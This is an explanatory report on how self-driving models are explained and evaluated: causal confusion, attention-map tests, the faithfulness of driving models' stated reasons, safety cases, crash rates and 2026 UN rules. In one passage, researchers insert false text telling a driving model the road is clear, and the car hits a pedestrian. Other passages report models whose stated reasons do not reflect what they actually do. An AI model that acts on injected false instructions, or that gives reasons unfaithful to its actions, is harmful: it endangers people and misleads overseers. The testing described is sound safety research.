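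The limits of tyre grip may explain why the sensitivity jumps at low friction. Tyres can provide a sideways acceleration of at most about 9.8 m/s² times the friction coefficient, which is 3.9 m/s² at a friction of 0.4 and 2.9 m/s² at 0.3. The lane change needs 3 m/s², which is about three-quarters of the available grip at 0.4 and slightly more than all of it at 0.3. Schubert and colleagues saw the controller make abrupt steering changes as it approached its limits. The threshold of 0.4 therefore probably applies only to this lane change, and a gentler one should have a lower threshold. The three examples vary one condition at a time, so they don't show how changing another condition would move the threshold.

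For ordinary driving on dry roads, these results give little reason to insist on a complicated model. An earlier study by the same group found that this model and a simpler linear one have similar sensitivities, so the simpler model's parameters don't need to be much more accurate. If the domain includes snow or ice, the developer should test the model further, exclude those conditions or make the car drive more gently by reducing its speed and sideways acceleration.

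Low sensitivity alone is not a good reason to choose a model. A model that ignored friction would have zero sensitivity to it and would be dangerous on ice. The simulation also used the same equations for the controller and the car, so it shows how parameter errors would spread but not whether the equations describe a real car.

### Causal confusion

Many driving systems use imitation learning, which adjusts a network until its output matches what human drivers did in recordings. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy. A policy can copy the driver well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the camera picture includes the dashboard, the network may learn to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian steps into the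 road.

In a made-up example, the camera takes 10 pictures a second and the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong for the first picture of each braking spell, when the light is still off, and for the first picture afterwards, when it is still on. It is right for the other 598 of each minute's 600 pictures, or 99.7%. A rule based on pedestrians has to predict exactly when the driver will press the pedal, so it may well score lower. But on the road, a car that follows the first rule never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking starts.

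This is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the driver's action instead of on its cause. Held-out recordings can't reveal the mistake, because the light and the braking occur together in those too. The same problem arises with dose × type and the absolute value of dose, which agree in every case that occurs. In driving, however, the unfamiliar cases appear as soon as the network takes over from the human.

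Extra information can therefore make a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game, which compared driving policies with and without access to the car's past positions:

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Driving distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
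| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information predicted the recordings better but drove worse. Collision counts varied widely, so the exact ratio is not very informative. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern when they added the player's previous action to the screen in the video game Pong. The network predicted held-out recordings more accurately but scored lower in the game.

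They propose testing possible causes by intervening. With n candidate inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, so they train one network that works with any subset of the inputs. They then try different subsets in the game and keep those that perform well, or ask an expert what to do in situations where the network's actions vary most between subsets. A developer can also use the basic single-case measurement by erasing the brake light from a picture while leaving the pedestrian in place. This would expose the shortcut in one run, but only if someone suspects the light.

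*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes causal confusion as a continuing hazard. In one well-known form, the inertia problem, a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. According to the paper, each form has so far needed either its own fix or an expensive general one, consulting an expert while the policy runs, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another. Some researchers attribute these failures to feedback between the car's actions and its inputs rather than to causal confusion. Either way, a good score on recordings is weak evidence that a policy can drive.

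### Testing attention maps by changing the picture

Heat maps may help a developer check whether a network uses the pedestrian or the dashboard. Because of the weaknesses of image attributions described earlier, the developer should first check that the highlighted regions affect the output.

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) studied a network that predicts steering from a front camera. The network assigns attention weights to parts of the picture, which form a heat map. Kim and Canny grouped the highlighted points into regions, then blacked out one region at a time and ran the network again. In two datasets, 62% and 58% of the regions had no real effect on the prediction, so they removed those regions from the map. The attention layer did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. On one dataset, the average steering error was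 between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with the layer and 2.54 degrees without it.

The raw maps clearly overstated how much of the image mattered, but the filtered maps may omit regions the network uses. If the left and right lane markings are each enough to steer by, blacking out only one doesn't change the steering, so the filter removes both. In Oh's terms, these regions are redundant. Images with black patches are also unlike the training data, and the network may respond to the patch itself.

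In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) avoided the redundancy problem by moving all the highlighted regions together. Across 200 pictures, moving these regions changed the steering of NVIDIA's PilotNet nearly as much as moving the whole picture, while moving only the background had a much smaller effect. The test supports the map as a whole but doesn't show which of the highlighted objects mattered.

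### Driving models that state their reasons

Some newer driving systems produce written reasons for their actions. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and produces both text and a planned path, called a trajectory. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced a model that writes a "chain of causation", for example that the car should slow down because the traffic light is red. Its training rewards consistency between the reasons and the actions.

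A sentence like this is much easier to understand than a heat map, but it is another output of the model. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, warns that in some designs the text and the trajectory come from the same visual information, and the trajectory does not depend on the text. The text may then match the trajectory without influencing it. To test whether the text has any influence, researchers have to replace it, keep the pictures the same and see whether the trajectory changes.

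Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, did this with three models in a driving simulator. One of them, ORION, looked convincing at first. Depending on the situation, its text agreed with its speed changes 74% to 100% of the time. But replacing the text on an empty road gave these results:

| Text given to ORION | Steps in which the planned distance shrank | Average change in planned distance |
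|---|---|---|
| Text the model had once written before braking | 81.9% | −0.437 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.429 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.846 m |

The text affects the trajectory, but its meaning does not explain the effect.

Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, drove in line with its text less often, partly because its text still included instructions to brake after the car had slowed to a crawl. But the meaning of the text influenced the driving. A false report of a pedestrian shortened the planned distance over the next two seconds by 0.35 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a false report of a stopped car throughout a drive, the car had travelled 20 metres less after 5.9 seconds. In both models, therefore, how often text and action agreed was a misleading guide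 to whether the text influenced the driving.

Text that influences driving can also cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues made the text state that the road was clear and the car should accelerate when a pedestrian was near the kerb. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, and in three of four when the pedestrian stood in the middle. Even with the false text, it always stopped for a stationary car in its lane, and without the false text it stopped in every case. The effect of the text thus depends on how conspicuous the obstacle is. The simulator's images differ from Alpamayo's training data, which probably makes the model rely more on text than it would on real roads.

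Tests on recordings of real driving give similar results. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of changing the meaning of the models' reasons, after subtracting the effect of merely rewording them. For Alpamayo 1.5, this effect was 14% to 19% as large as that of blanking the cameras. For ORION and another model, AutoVLA, changing the meaning had an average effect of about 3%, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler had an effect of about 16%.

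### When the stated reason and the trajectory disagree

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's trajectory matched the direction stated in its text. AutoVLA's matched in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset, although the content of its text hardly affected its trajectory. Alpamayo 1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance.

The second result probably exaggerates the mismatch. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by which side the trajectory ended on, but a car that moves slightly left within its lane can still end up to the right if the road bends right. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) took the shape of the road into account in *Drive the Thoughts*. They examined 150 pairs of reasons and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5, and judged the reasons before considering the trajectories. A third of the reasons were unreliable, mostly because they cited something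 the pictures did not support, such as a car ahead that was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 74 matched the trajectory.

Seven of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 matched ones, so a mismatch was a warning sign. But even a perfect mismatch detector would raise 19 false alarms among these 100 cases and miss two of the nine unsafe trajectories. The automatic detectors that Yu and colleagues built made mistakes, although giving them information about the lanes helped. The detectors also depend on reliable reasons, which people had to select by hand. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so these proportions don't apply to ordinary driving.

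Another way to evaluate these models is to ask them about causes. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about which objects affect the car now, which could soon affect it and which are irrelevant. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Across the models, accuracy on the questions had a correlation of −0.1 with trajectory error. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result doesn't support the idea that models that answer well also drive well.

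Chembu and colleagues also replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasons in one scene and found no change in its trajectory. One scene is weak evidence against the effects that Nguyen, Manalu and their colleagues measured, but it is a reminder that the text's influence on the trajectory depends on context.

Developers are trying to connect a driving model's stated reasoning more closely to its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) trains a driving model with one reward for accurate trajectories and another for faithful reasoning. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that errors in the text become more dangerous if the text controls the car more tightly. The car therefore still needs protection against those errors, even though faithful reasoning makes its behavior easier to understand.

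### What a case for safety contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. That claim rests on narrower ones, such as that the car detects pedestrians at night or slows down on slippery roads, each with its own evidence. A sensitivity analysis like the one by Schubert and colleagues could support the claim about slippery roads, but only alongside tests of a real car.

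Scenario tests provide much of the evidence. A tester puts the car into a defined situation, varies the details and checks what it does. The trials with pedestrians show why the details matter, since the false text was always fatal near the kerb but not in the middle of the road. Ten conditions with four settings each give more than a million combinations, too many to test, so the choice of scenarios also has to be justified. If the tests take place in a simulator, there must be evidence that the results carry over to real roads.

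Crash rates per distance driven are the most direct evidence of safety, but the rates of the rarest crashes take a long time to measure. If a system has driven n miles without a fatal crash, the upper 95% confidence limit on its fatal crash rate is about 3/n. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the system must therefore drive about 300 million miles without one to show that it does better. Less serious crashes are more common, so evidence about them accumulates faster.

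The comparison also has to cover the same driving conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have four crashes per million miles in cities and one on motorways, and drive equally far on both. Their overall rate is 2.5. An automated car that drives only on motorways and has 1.5 crashes per million miles looks 40% safer than the average human driver, but it crashes 50% more often than people do on motorways. A large software update also complicates the comparison, because the earlier miles were recorded with a different model. Two versions with the same average accuracy can behave differently under unusual conditions, as D'Amour and colleagues found with image classifiers.

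Trust in autonomous cars requires monitoring after release as well as evidence collected beforehand. Monitoring can detect when a car leaves the conditions it was designed for, record near misses and show whether a new version has made some situation more dangerous. Passengers can't inspect the model, but published crash rates and the withdrawal of unsafe vehicles can give the public reason to trust the cars less when they become less reliable.

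### UN and US rules at the end of 2026

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes rules built around a safety case and a safety management system (the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks). Manufacturers must also monitor vehicles in use and record data. ERTICO's article of the same title adds that virtual tests must be credible. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

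One of the package's two regulations is a global technical regulation. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed it together. Countries still have to turn this type of regulation into national law. China is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed requirements for systems that may ask a human to take over and systems that need no human within their domain.

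The United States helped to write the global regulation, but its adoption in Geneva did not by itself change US law. As of 2025, manufacturers certified their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and no federal agency had to approve an automated driving system before it went on the road. The federal road safety agency could demand crash reports, investigate defects and order recalls, while states such as California issued their own permits. This approach relies more on evidence from vehicles already in use.

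### What explanation adds after a crash

After a crash, investigators have time to study an explanation. If the car stored its camera images, other inputs and software version, they can run the model again with one thing changed. If the car hit a pedestrian, for example, they might remove a reflection, make the pedestrian more visible or replace the model's stated reason. If the planned path now avoids the pedestrian, they have found a change that would have changed the model's plan at that moment. They could not run this test if the recorder stored only the times when the system was on.

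A replay of one moment doesn't show how the whole drive would have gone, because earlier braking would have changed all the later camera images. Finding that out requires simulating the scene, and the result depends on how realistic the simulation is. Investigators also have to look beyond the model. The camera may have been dirty, the brakes may have failed, or the company may have allowed the car to drive outside the conditions it was designed for.

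A car's stated reason for a decision needs particular care as evidence. Suppose a car logs that the road is clear just before it hits a pedestrian. In Alpamayo 1.5, that false statement could have helped cause the crash, whereas in ORION it could have accompanied the decision without its meaning affecting it. Only a test on the model can show which happened, so an investigator who simply quotes the log may blame the wrong part of the system.

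### Where manufacturers, regulators and critics differ

CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that manufacturers want common rules because they fear that a vehicle developed for one country may not be allowed in another. A safety case also suits them because it doesn't impose one design or a single performance score. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this flexibility as central to the UN approach. But the company with the most to gain writes the safety argument and chooses much of the evidence, so the quality of the outside audit matters a great deal.

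The international motoring federation FIA supports the rules but cautions in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they are not a "definitive validation" of the technology. This is sensible, since adopting a procedure for judging vehicles does not show that any particular vehicle is safe.

Researchers also disagree about the reasons a driving model states for its actions. NVIDIA's researchers present them as a way to connect reasoning with action, and Yu and colleagues want to use them to catch unsafe plans. Manalu and colleagues object that a reason can be plausible without being a faithful explanation. The experiments support this objection, but the stated reasons could still be one input to a safety monitor, since a mismatch between the text and the action can signal danger even if the text did not cause the action. A manufacturer that presents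 the text to passengers or courts as the reason for a manoeuvre makes a stronger claim, and should have to show that changing the text's meaning changes the manoeuvre under the conditions in which the car drives.
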